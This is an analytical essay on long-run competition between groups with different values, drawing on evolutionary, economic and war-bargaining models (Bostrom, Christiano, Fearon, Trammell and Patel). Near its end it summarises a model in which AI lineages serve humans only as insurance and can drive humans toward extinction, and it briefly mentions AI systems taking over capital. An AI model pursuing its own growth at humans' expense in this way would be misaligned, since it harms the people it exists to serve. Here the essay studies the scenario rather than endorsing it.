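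Bostrom uses the term **eudaemonic agents** for those who keep both consciousness and an interest in such pursuits. They lose ground because they reinvest less. Suppose two uploads start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year. The first reinvests everything, and the second spends a fifth of its income on music and friends, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. After 250 years the second upload is about 18,000 times as rich as at the start, but its share of their joint wealth has fallen from a half to about 8 per cent.

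Bostrom points out that eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of wealth and population falls towards zero. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that a tiny and inefficient minority could keep its property for ever.

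Bostrom argues that even if competition has these effects, people still have time to dance because humanity is out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men want that. For two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population, which has raised incomes far above subsistence. This was possible because people had only a weak desire for large families and because humans reproduce and mature slowly. Uploads could copy themselves faster than any economy could grow, and without limits on copying their incomes would fall to subsistence, leaving them nothing to spend on music.

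One reason for hope that Bostrom considers is that dancing and poetry may be useful as display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and future agents might also need signals that are hard to fake. But much of this display serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor could also inspect an upload directly, as a lender today reads bank statements instead of looking at the borrower's watch. And some displays that are hard to fake have little value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for standing by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

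People who value eudaemonic lives might pay for them, but Bostrom thinks the market may still provide too few. More productive rivals could rob eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that disadvantage them. The group could also shrink as members adopt other values. People who want such lives to exist in the distant future may each leave others to pay for them.

Bostrom does not think open conflict would necessarily eliminate eudaemonic agents. Unlike plants, agents can form alliances, and technology might let them bind themselves permanently. Some eudaemonic agents could join the side that eventually won and be safe from then on. He nevertheless argues for a singleton, because a single country that subsidised leisure would fall behind others that did not, and its leaders might foresee this and give up the policy early.

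The arithmetic is correct, but it compares someone who spends with someone who does not. It does not show that the person who reinvests everything has worthless aims, since she may be saving for something worthwhile.

### Descendants as an explicit aim

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson expects that, with enough further evolution, people will know plainly that they want more descendants. Someone with this explicit aim can work out what serves it in varied and changing conditions. People today instead want food, sex, status and children, a mix of desires that led their ancestors to reproduce in the conditions of the time. Contraception separated sex from reproduction for people who mainly wanted sex, but it did not stop anyone who wanted children from having them.

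Hanson thinks the prediction holds under almost any social order. If crowds punish those who break their norms, selection favours people who please crowds. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who can influence that government, and under an autocrat it favours those who can win his approval. He thinks the prediction also holds for artificial descendants, and for communities or work teams that reproduce as units.

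Hanson writes that people may decide they do not care to win this contest, but must then accept that "tendencies like yours will become a declining fraction of future behavior". He applies this even to good deeds. If building a useful bridge leaves someone with fewer descendants than her rivals, and her public spirit is heritable, fewer public-spirited people will be around to build the next bridge.

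He thinks the only escape is to stop evolution or slow it almost to a stop. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the result would be slow decay. In a note added later, he allowed that there might be several equilibria, including one in which trying to leave descendants also happened to serve other values, but he doubted that anyone could preserve the conditions for it over long periods.

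### Patience instead of selfishness

Christiano starts from the same process but draws a different conclusion about motives. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist started making people happy at once, her rival would take everything else. She would do better to gather and defend resources, or join with others to stop him, and use her share to make people happy later. While they compete, she behaves much as he does. Selection acts on behaviour, so it would not favour his aim over hers.

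History appears to contradict this, because evolution has produced creatures that mostly look after themselves and their kin. Christiano's explanation is that two conditions have not held so far. One is long-range planning. Animals follow drives and habits with immediate effects rather than planning towards a distant outcome, so evolution could make them spread only by giving them drives that lead to spreading. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while those with another purpose find it hard to expand without compromising that purpose.

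The other condition is that a group passes on its values faithfully. Children inherit their parents' values very imperfectly, and a foundation can grow only by hiring, so new staff gradually pull it back towards the values of the population they come from. The technologies MacAskill describes would remove much of this difficulty.

Christiano argues that where both conditions hold, the present generation shapes the next, and those who care most about the future have the most influence on it. Patient investors earn higher returns and accumulate wealth. Parents who care about later generations may have more children. Politicians who care about government in a hundred years work towards that instead of winning this year. Influence shifts from desires about one's own life to wishes about the long-run course of society.

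Whether this outcome is good depends on what patient people want. Christiano expects their aims to resemble the moral views people profess, because he thinks few would want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves and most want their values to improve with reflection. He thinks a future shaped by humanity's long-term wishes might be ten times worse, by his own standards, than one shaped by his wishes, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that these impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

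The argument gives more reason to expect that people's aims will survive than that their lives will be good. An altruist who postpones every pleasure until the competition ends lives much as the workers do in Bostrom's second scenario, and so do her heirs. Once she starts to spend, her share of resources also begins to shrink, unless by then nobody can take advantage of her spending. She therefore needs the competition to end, for example in a settled division of resources. If it never ends, Hanson's prediction fits better, because people who want descendants for their own sake never need to spend on anything else.

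### How patient savers come to own the capital

Economists have a precise measure of patience. A person's yearly discount factor, β, is the weight she gives to a satisfaction one year from now, compared with the same satisfaction today. Suppose that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call logarithmic utility, and that a household lives entirely on its wealth. It then does best to spend a fraction 1 − β of its wealth every year, whatever return it earns. If it earns 5 per cent, the growth factor R is 1.05, and wealth w changes as follows:

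w(next year) = β × R × w(this year)

Compare a patient household with a discount factor of 0.99 and an impatient one with 0.97. They spend 1 and 3 per cent of their wealth a year. Both earn the same return, so R cancels out of the comparison, and the ratio of patient to impatient wealth grows by 0.99/0.97, or about 2.06 per cent a year. If patient households start with 1 per cent of all wealth, they reach half when that growth has multiplied the ratio by 99:

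t = ln(99) / ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 225 years

They hold about 7 per cent after 100 years, 37 per cent after 200 and 82 per cent after 300.

How the impatient households fare depends on the return. At 5 per cent, their wealth grows by 1.85 per cent a year, so after 225 years they are about 62 times as rich, although their share has halved. In an ordinary economy the return would not stay so high, because each additional machine adds less than the last. In the standard growth model, which *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) explains in terms of supply and demand, the return after wear and tear settles at the rate that savers require for waiting.

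With two kinds of saver, the more patient determine that rate. A discount factor of 0.97 corresponds to a required return of about 3.1 per cent, and one of 0.99 to about 1.0 per cent. Once capital is so plentiful that it yields less than 3.1 per cent, the impatient start to run down their wealth, but the patient keep adding to theirs until the return falls to 1 per cent. The wealth of the impatient then shrinks by 2 per cent a year, which would reduce it to about a hundredth in 225 years. This is called the Ramsey-Becker result. Frank Ramsey conjectured it in the 1920s, and Robert Becker proved a version of it in 1980. In Becker's model, households also earn wages but cannot borrow. The most patient end up with all the capital, and the rest live on their wages.

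The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley added uncertainty. In their analysis, traders can bet on every future event, and total resources neither vanish nor grow without limit. A trader's survival then depends only on patience and on accuracy of belief:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each event and q is the trader's estimate. The sum is zero for a trader whose estimates are right and rises as the estimates get worse. Traders with the highest index survive, and the wealth of the others shrinks to nothing. Willingness to take risks can affect who survives only if some bets are unavailable, and in that case even accurate beliefs may not be enough to survive.

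Mistaken beliefs can easily cancel an advantage in patience. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening each year, but the patient household believes the chance is 60 per cent and bets accordingly. The error lowers its index by 0.0204, which is almost exactly its advantage over a household with a discount factor of 0.97 and correct beliefs. A devout community that saved for distant descendants but misjudged probabilities this badly would do no better in the long run than less patient neighbours whose beliefs were correct.

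Patience also gives less of an advantage when heirs don't inherit it. Suppose that every 30 years a quarter of patient wealth passes to heirs who spend like the impatient. The equation for defection in the population models then implies that the share of patient wealth settles at about 53 per cent instead of rising towards 100. If more than about 46 per cent goes to such heirs in each generation, the share falls from the start. This may be why patient people don't already own almost all of the world's wealth.

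### Saving after full automation

Trammell and Patel (2025) offer another explanation in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, but argue that it will stop applying. Labour and capital have so far depended on each other. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited the inequality that saving could cause. They therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that savers' wealth has historically grown faster than everyone else's. But if AI and robots can do all the work, additional machines would be useful without additional workers, and returns need not fall. Income would come almost entirely from owning capital, and differences in saving would compound.

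The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after automation, the figure for income might stabilise at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more, and they can invest where others cannot, such as in private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Inequality might therefore keep growing. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo had already argued in *Uneven Growth* (2021) that automation increases inequality by raising capital owners' incomes.

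On Trammell and Patel's account, wealth eventually goes to those who start richest, are most patient, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to that patience and level of risk. The Kelly rule gives the right amount of risk, which is the amount that maximises the average growth rate of wealth. Suppose a yearly bet at even odds wins 55 per cent of the time. Someone who stakes 10 per cent of her wealth each year can expect it to grow by about 0.5 per cent a year over the long run. If she stakes 30 per cent, her average winnings rise, but her wealth will typically shrink by 1.6 per cent a year because the losses compound. If she never bets, her wealth does not grow. Over a long enough time, people who invest roughly by the rule end up with nearly all the wealth.

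A family without wages could never recover from a generation of lavish spending, so it matters whether a family can commit its heirs to saving. Trammell and Patel expect people to use trusts more, to pass on wealth while preventing heirs from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would also gain. In the United States a foundation must spend 5 per cent of its assets a year, but that would hardly slow its growth if returns were many times higher. Such trusts and foundations would meet Christiano's condition of faithful transmission by legal means.

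Large families would be a handicap in this world, because they divide an inheritance among more heirs. Trammell and Patel therefore reject the forecast that groups with high birth rates will dominate the future, unless governments limit inequality. If a law capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, a group's wealth could no longer grow far out of proportion to its size, and groups with many children would gain. A compulsory minimum rate of spending would also prevent careful savers from accumulating wealth faster than everyone else. Which values competition favours would thus depend partly on tax law, ranging from saving if there is no redistribution to having many children if there is a great deal.

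Albrecht thinks the extreme version is unlikely. For capital to grow without limit, the return on the next machine must exceed depreciation plus the return savers require, at every level of wealth. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to yield 33 per cent. If yields fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to owners and the rest to workers. He adds that if people become more patient as they grow richer, an early lead would reinforce itself.

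Albrecht's objection reduces the stakes, because impatient people would still have wages to live on, but it leaves most of the selection in place. In Becker's model, patient households still end up with the capital even though labour keeps its share of income.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows mathematically from the premises, but thinks the premises absurd. He argues that several are unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that private property stays secure at any scale. His greatest worry is that AI systems would take over the capital, but his doubt about property applies equally to human groups. If 2 per cent of the population came to own 95 per cent of the wealth, they would keep it only if the other 98 per cent continued to respect their ownership. Where voters remain in control, he would expect them to redistribute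 on a large scale. To keep its share, a patient group would therefore also need armed protection or the consent of its neighbours.

### The cost of keeping values stable

In a comment on *Why might the future be good?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that agents who plan far ahead and keep their values fixed may be too inefficient to survive. Such an agent has to check that every successor shares its aims, and it may have to refuse improvements that would change them, while its competitors can adopt whatever works. Dai thought people might not be able to build a stable agent in time that could compete with such rivals, even if it could last as a singleton.

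Suppose the abstainers in the opening case are the patient group, with a discount factor of 0.99, because they want to leave the valley to their descendants as they found it. The augmenters have a discount factor of 0.97 and earn 5 per cent a year. The abstainers keep pace if they earn at least 2.9 per cent on their farms and savings. But if technology raises the augmenters' return to 10 per cent while the abstainers still earn 2.9 per cent, the ratio of augmenter to abstainer wealth doubles about every 15 years.

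The advantage of patience also has an upper limit. Even a household that spent nothing would gain only about 3 per cent a year on one that spends 3 per cent of its wealth. Differences in productivity have no such limit, so patience decides the outcome only between groups that are about equally productive. Augmentation is likely to make groups less equal in productivity.

Christiano replied that a competitor who cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run and could win only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He put the chance that people would manage the transition at between 50 and 90 per cent, partly because he thought they all wanted the same outcome. His reply is persuasive about rivals who cannot plan at all, but less so about the augmenters, who may plan well for 50 years and be far more productive.

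### Patient fanatics

Patient people may also have harmful values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists have also cared intensely about the future. The Center is a research organisation that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Crawford divides the population into short-termists, long-termists whose values are close to Christiano's, and fanatics, who also think long-term, and uses the replicator equation to model how each group's share changes.

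In his example, the benign long-termists start with 1 per cent of the population and a growth rate of 1.5 per time step. The fanatics start with 0.2 per cent and a rate of 1.8, and the short-termists make up the rest, with a rate of 1. Solving the equation shows that the benign group's share climbs to just over 20 per cent at about step eight, then falls back to roughly 1 per cent by step 20. The fanatics overtake the benign group after about five steps and hold half of the population by the time the benign share peaks. Patient people do take over in this example, as Christiano predicted, but they are the fanatics and not the people he had in mind.

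Crawford invented the rates, and he finds it implausible that fanatics would grow faster indefinitely. In another of his examples, several fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the other fanatical groups are at 0.8. The benign group, growing steadily at 1.5, eventually outnumbers them because only the average rate over time matters. He thinks impartial concern for everyone attracts people in peace and prosperity, while fanatical movements spread in times of fear, when people want a strong identity and a simple answer. Augmentation that quickly ruined many livelihoods might create such times.

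A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Careful reasoners may achieve more per person, and people who compromise find more allies. But fanatics are more willing to seize power by force and silence opponents, so a small group of them can do great damage.

Crawford also doubts that patience brings influence. People who care about the long run have reasons to hesitate before acting drastically, because they give more weight to the size of a possible disaster, are more aware of how little they can predict, and are less sure that they would keep their present values after reflection. A politician with only short-term aims lacks these reasons for hesitating and may still change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

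Blume and Easley's result implies that if influence is wealth and markets work well, hesitant people lose no influence as long as they keep saving and judge the odds correctly. But if influence comes from irreversible acts, such as locking in a constitution, the first to act may win regardless of how patient they are. Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. His examples support that caution, but they cannot show that fanatics have the advantage.

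### Whether harsh competition produces cooperation

Bostrom and Christiano both treat kindness and play as things that may or may not survive competition. In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that competition created them. He was discussing a future with very many competing AI systems, but his argument also applies to human groups because he takes it from biology and the theory of repeated games.

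Millidge was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who feared that AI systems able to copy themselves would compete so hard that they lost every value except growth. Millidge observes that plankton already live under such competition in a nearly uniform ocean, and that it has produced great diversity rather than one species that replaced the rest. An organism has a limited supply of energy and cannot be best at everything. Each species creates openings for others, and when one becomes very successful, its rivals benefit from specialising against it, which is another case of frequency dependence.

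He begins his explanation of human values with the strength of groups. People who cooperate defeat people who fight alone, so selection favoured friendship and affection. Cooperation also creates opportunities to cheat, and anger at cheats made people willing to punish them. He suggests that envy helped to prevent large differences of power. Each generation then turned these drives into ideas it could teach, such as honour, charity and justice. He regards liberalism as a later invention of the same sort, which lets people with different beliefs work together, and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On this view, values drift at random when selection weakens, and most drift is for the worse. Prosperity therefore does not protect good values, although Bostrom's account might suggest that it does.

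Several commenters on the transcript objected that Millidge had explained cooperative behaviour and not the values themselves. Someone who cooperates because it benefits them will betray an ally when it no longer does, and one commenter did not count such cooperation as friendship. Others observed that humans cooperate with one another but treat most other animals very badly. Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, but maintained that it can and that it did in human evolution. He allowed that future cooperation might exclude humans.

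The objection about animals also applies to the abstainers, because augmenters might be loyal and generous to one another and still have no reason to include a weaker neighbour. Millidge himself lists the conditions under which cooperative values evolve: roughly equal power, gains from trade, cheating that people have to guard against, memory and reputation, good communication, and limits on computing power. Limits on computing power matter because people who cannot calculate the best moment to steal do better with a rule against stealing.

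Augmentation could weaken most of these conditions. Minds that calculated every case afresh would not need rules. If they could read one another's thoughts, nobody could cheat, and the values that exist to deter cheating might fade, though Millidge thinks this could be good. Groups with a single aim would find less to trade than people who want many things. Longer lives and better memories would have the opposite effect, because they make reputation matter more.

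The loss of equal power is the most serious for groups like the abstainers, as a standard example from game theory shows. Suppose two groups each earn 3 from every honest deal. One can cheat and earn 5 once, but the other then refuses to trade, leaving the cheat with 1 in each later round. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating, on average, if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. If augmentation lets the stronger group earn 2.5 per round without the weaker one, that chance must be at least 80 per cent. If it can earn 3 alone, it loses nothing in later rounds by cheating, so cheating earns more however patient it is and however likely the groups are to meet again.

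Millidge distinguishes a party that is more powerful than anyone else from one that is more powerful than everyone else combined. In the first case, the others can still join forces against it, and cooperation remains useful. The abstainers' prospects would then depend on whether the augmenters were one bloc or many rivals, some of whom might want the abstainers as allies.

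## Models of war, agreement and dependence between unequal groups

A group that no longer needs its neighbours has less reason to deal honestly with them, but it still has a reason not to fight them, because war destroys lives and wealth. Fearon (1995) starts from these losses in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Whatever division of land or power a war leads to, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they fail to agree.

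In his example, two players divide $100. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, let p be the chance that side A wins, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share x lies in the **bargaining range**:

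p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

Inequality alone doesn't eliminate this range. If the augmenters had a 90 per cent chance of winning and the costs were again $20 each, they would accept any share above $70. War would be worth minus $10 to the abstainers, so they would rather hand over everything than fight. The model then predicts peace, but the weaker group may lose all its land.

The result needs three assumptions. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share. And they must be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks states can nearly always divide it, if necessary by bringing in other issues or by paying each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Groups with different values may find this harder, since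 a community that holds a valley sacred may refuse to sell half of it at any price.

### Hidden strength

The sides may fail to reach a deal because each has private information about its own strength. If both players in the example are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Sharing what they know is difficult because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a battle plan makes it less likely to work. A small group may also fight a war it expects to lose, to show others that it is hard to subdue. Fearon mentions Finland and the Chechens as possible cases.

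Augmentation could make this problem worse, since neither community would have seen the augmenters' new abilities used in a war. It could also supply remedies. Assadi mentions reliable lie detectors and cryptographic methods that prove a claim while revealing nothing else. With such methods, a country could prove that it could still strike back after a nuclear attack without disclosing where its missiles are. He thinks it is too early to say whether technology will help openness more than deception.

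### When the balance of power is shifting

Two groups that know everything about each other can still go to war if the stronger one cannot make a believable promise. Suppose the augmenters and the abstainers share a territory that yields 100 in each of ten periods. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes the whole yield from then on. The abstainers now have a 0.5 chance of winning, but augmentation will cut that to 0.2 after the first period.

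If the abstainers fight now, they can expect half of 1,000, minus the cost of the war:

0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490

If they wait, nine periods worth 900 remain, and fighting at that point is worth much less:

0.2 × 900 − 10 = 170

The augmenters then have no reason to leave the abstainers more than a total of 170 over all nine periods. The augmenters can add at most the whole yield of the first period, which is 100. Waiting is therefore worth at most 270 to the abstainers, and they attack.

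War leaves both sides worse off than sharing every period's yield equally, which would give each 500 instead of the 490 it can expect from fighting. But once the first period is over, the augmenters can cut the abstainers' remaining income from 450 to 170, and the abstainers will still prefer that to fighting. The abstainers know this in advance, so they don't believe a promise to keep sharing equally. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. This can happen even if neither side is unusually greedy or mistaken about the other's motives.

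More destructive weapons do little to discourage the abstainers from fighting now. They make war less attractive, but they also reduce what the abstainers could later obtain by threatening to fight. In this example, the abstainers would prefer to wait only if their losses from a war exceeded 400.

A slower shift in power makes peace easier to keep. If the abstainers' chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in nine equal steps, the augmenters could keep the peace by giving up 80 of the first period's yield, about 73 of the second's and less each time after that. If the chance fell in a single step, they could compensate for a fall to 0.45 but not to 0.44. War becomes a danger when one side's prospects worsen by more in a single period than the other side can compensate for in that period.

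Augmentation that works through births and schooling would change the balance of power over generations, which leaves time for such payments. AI or uploading could change it much faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states. It claims that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the problem of promises, create a significant risk of war just before one state develops AI far beyond human ability.

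A group that is already weak has no such reason to fight. If the abstainers' chance of winning falls from 0.1 to 0.02, fighting now is worth 90 to them, but the augmenters can offer them up to 108 to wait. The risk of preventive war is therefore highest while the groups are still close in strength. After that, the abstainers are more likely to lose their share peacefully.

The model cannot predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A rapid shift in power creates a motive to attack, but it is little help in predicting whether a given community will do so.

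### What could bind the stronger side

Two firms in the same country rarely face this problem, because a court can force either to keep a contract. The augmenters and the abstainers also live under one government, so a constitution that protected the abstainers' land might be enough. It would no longer be enough if the shift in power gave the augmenters control of the courts and the police.

The stronger side can also give up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by doing so, since it avoids being attacked while it is still weak. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets the practice in this way. In the example, the augmenters would have to leave the abstainers a 45 per cent chance of winning. They could normally do this by sharing the technology, but the abstainers refuse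 it, so the augmenters would have to limit their own strength.

A third party could also hold money as a guarantee. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit large sums and forfeit them if they break the terms, and Assadi suggests doing the same for peace treaties. If the augmenters promised equal shares and broke the promise after the first period, they would save 280. The deposit would have to exceed 280, which is more than a quarter of everything the territory yields in ten periods. It would also have to be held where the augmenters could not seize it. Cryptographic escrow services, which need no bank or court, already exist, but so far they mostly serve ransomware gangs and other criminals.

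Bostrom and Shulman have imagined rivals jointly building "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. This works only if neither side can sabotage the design. Assadi cites the Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks harmless to expert readers. In the 2015 task, two states had agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons and needed a program to confirm that each object presented was a real weapon. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object containing very little fissile material passed the test. A state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

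The most ambitious proposal is a treaty enforced by AGI. It would extend the AGI-run institution described earlier to two countries. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, credits that institution to *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. All the AI systems and robots in both countries' armies and police forces would have to obey the treaty, and to watch for and prevent attempts to build systems that would not obey it.

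Each side would need proof that the other had complied. That requires great progress in interpretability, the study of AI systems' internal workings, so that inspectors could identify a system's aims. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle. He expects both parties would often want such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict. Assadi is more doubtful because, if future systems resemble very large versions of today's neural networks, their code may be no more transparent to them than human brains are to us.

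The abstainers would also have to depend on machines of a type they have rejected and could not inspect themselves. They would need a skilled third party with no stake in the outcome to inspect them. The whole system would have to work before the balance shifted, which in the example means by the end of the first period. If it does, the abstainers can expect a fair share, because the terms would be agreed while the two sides were equally strong. A treaty signed one period later would protect only the 170 they could still demand.

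### Defence dominance and the first division

Agreements matter less when attacks usually fail. **Defence dominance** is a condition in which holding territory or resources costs much less than taking them. Fearon shows how a related factor, the advantage or disadvantage of striking first, affects the bargaining range. Let p₁ be side A's chance of winning if it attacks and p₂ its chance if B attacks. A division is then safe, in the sense that neither side gains by a sudden attack, if

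p₁ − c₁ < x < p₂ + c₂

In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks wins three times out of four. Side A will attack unless it has at least $55, and B will attack unless A has at most $45, so no division prevents an attack. If attackers win only one time in five, the limits on A's share become $0 and $100, so neither side will attack under any division.

Under defence dominance, no one can gain by attacking, so each group can keep what it held when the condition began. An unequal division of resources is then as stable as an equal one, which makes the first division decisive. In the earlier case where the abstainers' share of joint income fell from a half to 0.7 per cent, defence dominance at the start would have secured them land worth half the total. If it had begun 250 years later, it would have secured whatever they had not yet sold.

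Groups that expect such a period have a reason to gather resources before it begins. The period would end competition, as Christiano's patient altruist needs it to. Assadi is unsure whether people would consume less now for benefits that may be so distant.

Assadi's main historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers could not reach these remote islands, so the Andamanese went on foraging. The sea protected them as well as a strong army would have, until other people's ships and navigation improved. Some futurists think distances in space could protect settlers in the same way.

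New technology could also end the protection that nuclear weapons give. A country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might be able to conquer the world. If every country could block them, the one with the best conventional forces might do so. A division therefore lasts only if defence keeps its advantage as technology changes. However, some offensive weapons may discourage war. Fearon argues that if technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, leaders who care most about survival may be less willing to fight.

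Even perfect defence would prevent only killing and dispossession by force. The abstainers' children could still join the augmenters, and families could still sell their farms. A group that wanted to use defence dominance to preserve its way of life would also have to keep its children from leaving and its members from selling their land.

### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi's three conditions for preventing an evolutionary future are world government, strong coordination among many powers, and strong defence. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Separate powers could agree on such bans if they were able to enforce them. With strong defence, each group could ignore its competitors without giving up its own future.

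The evidence on whether a world government will form is mixed. The largest units of social organisation have grown over time, from bands of foragers to empires and superpowers, but no state has ever ruled everyone. National elites might gradually hand power to global bodies, one country might conquer the rest, or a new religion or ideology might unite the world. An observer in the year 600 asking which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. A world government would also have to last, and one that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a small part of the time in which the Earth can support life.

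Large-scale coordination has some precedents. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They monitored one another without an outside authority. States have also restricted CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

Growing wealth might make agreement easier, since people who already have plenty gain less from taking more. But Assadi warns that this depends on present human psychology, and augmenters who redesigned their own desires might never have enough. He also considers whether people's values will converge as they learn more, but leaves the question open.

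From the three conditions he derives a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not assign values to the three probabilities. Suppose someone puts them at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so this person should think an evolutionary future at least 21 per cent likely. To bring that lower bound down to 1 per cent with three equal factors, each would have to be about 0.22, so the person would need to be 78 per cent confident in each safeguard even if the ones before it had failed. Near-certainty about a single safeguard would also be enough. Assadi concludes that people can dismiss the possibility only if they hold some very confident beliefs about the future.

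The product is a lower limit because the safeguards make choice possible without guaranteeing it. A world government might never use its power to stop harmful competition, or it might not know enough about the long-run effects of its decisions to choose well. But the limit holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing. Yudkowsky's conditions for selection give a reason to doubt this, because competition may have no consistent direction if groups copy their values badly or circumstances change quickly. If an evolutionary future were only 80 per cent likely with none of the safeguards, the limit would fall from 21 to about 17 per cent.

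The formula also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. If those outcomes are given a combined chance of 10 per cent, the result is multiplied by 0.9. Assadi sets aside the possibility of meeting civilisations from other planets, which would restart the competition.

Escaping an evolutionary future would not alone protect the abstainers, since people could still choose a future that displaces them. A world government could also become a lasting tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals to fall behind. Of the three conditions, only strong defence would give a small group security that didn't depend on the goodwill of larger ones, and only if the group had the means to defend itself.

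### Dependence as protection

A weak group may also be safe because a stronger one needs it. Lo and Zhao model this kind of protection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026, draft dated November). They study competition between humans and AI, so their results apply to human groups only where the model's assumptions fit them.

The AI population consists of units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a model. Units that share the same design and infrastructure form a lineage, and a single failure can hit all of them at once. A unit can spend everything it earns on copying itself, or give up a fraction c of its earnings to serve humans. After a failure, humans help units recover, favoring those that have served them. Serving humans therefore works like insurance, since it leaves a unit less to spend on copying in normal times but helps it recover after a failure.

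Selection favours lineages that devote some of their activity to helping humans, as insurance against failure. If failures occur with probability p in each generation, humans always recognise who has helped them, and the AI cannot repair itself, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when the helpful share of its activity is p/c, where c is the fraction of growth lost by a lineage that always helps. With failures in 2 per cent of generations and c at 10 per cent, that share is 20 per cent. It falls to zero once the lineage can provide for itself about a fifth of the repair that humans offer. Selection does not sustain helpfulness if one lineage makes humanity richer and humans then help every lineage equally, because its competitors share the benefit without slowing their own growth.

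In the model, helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth and selfish activity slows it down, and both effects become stronger as AI grows relative to humans. Selection may favour too little help to keep the human population growing. But humans have some protection if the AI cannot recover from failures alone. As the number of humans falls, they can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population, which reduces the harm to humans. Lo and Zhao prove that under their assumptions such an AI population cannot drive the number of humans to zero. In one simulation, the humans decline, the AI population collapses, the humans recover, and then the AI starts to grow again.

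This protection is weaker than it sounds. The proof rules out a permanent slide to zero, but does not show whether the two populations recover, level off or keep fluctuating. Like the earlier population equations, the model also leaves out random variation in births and deaths, which could wipe out a real community that had fallen to a few dozen people.

The protection can disappear once the AI population can repair itself and grow faster than humans without their help. Humans then win if helpful activity rises above a required level. They multiply, their capacity to repair increases, and this favours still more helpfulness. If helpful activity never reaches that level, humans normally decline towards zero while the AI population keeps growing. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at random times, and humans won within ten human generations in 52 per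 cent. In two runs they show in detail, five early failures slowed the AI enough for humans to win, but a single early failure did not.

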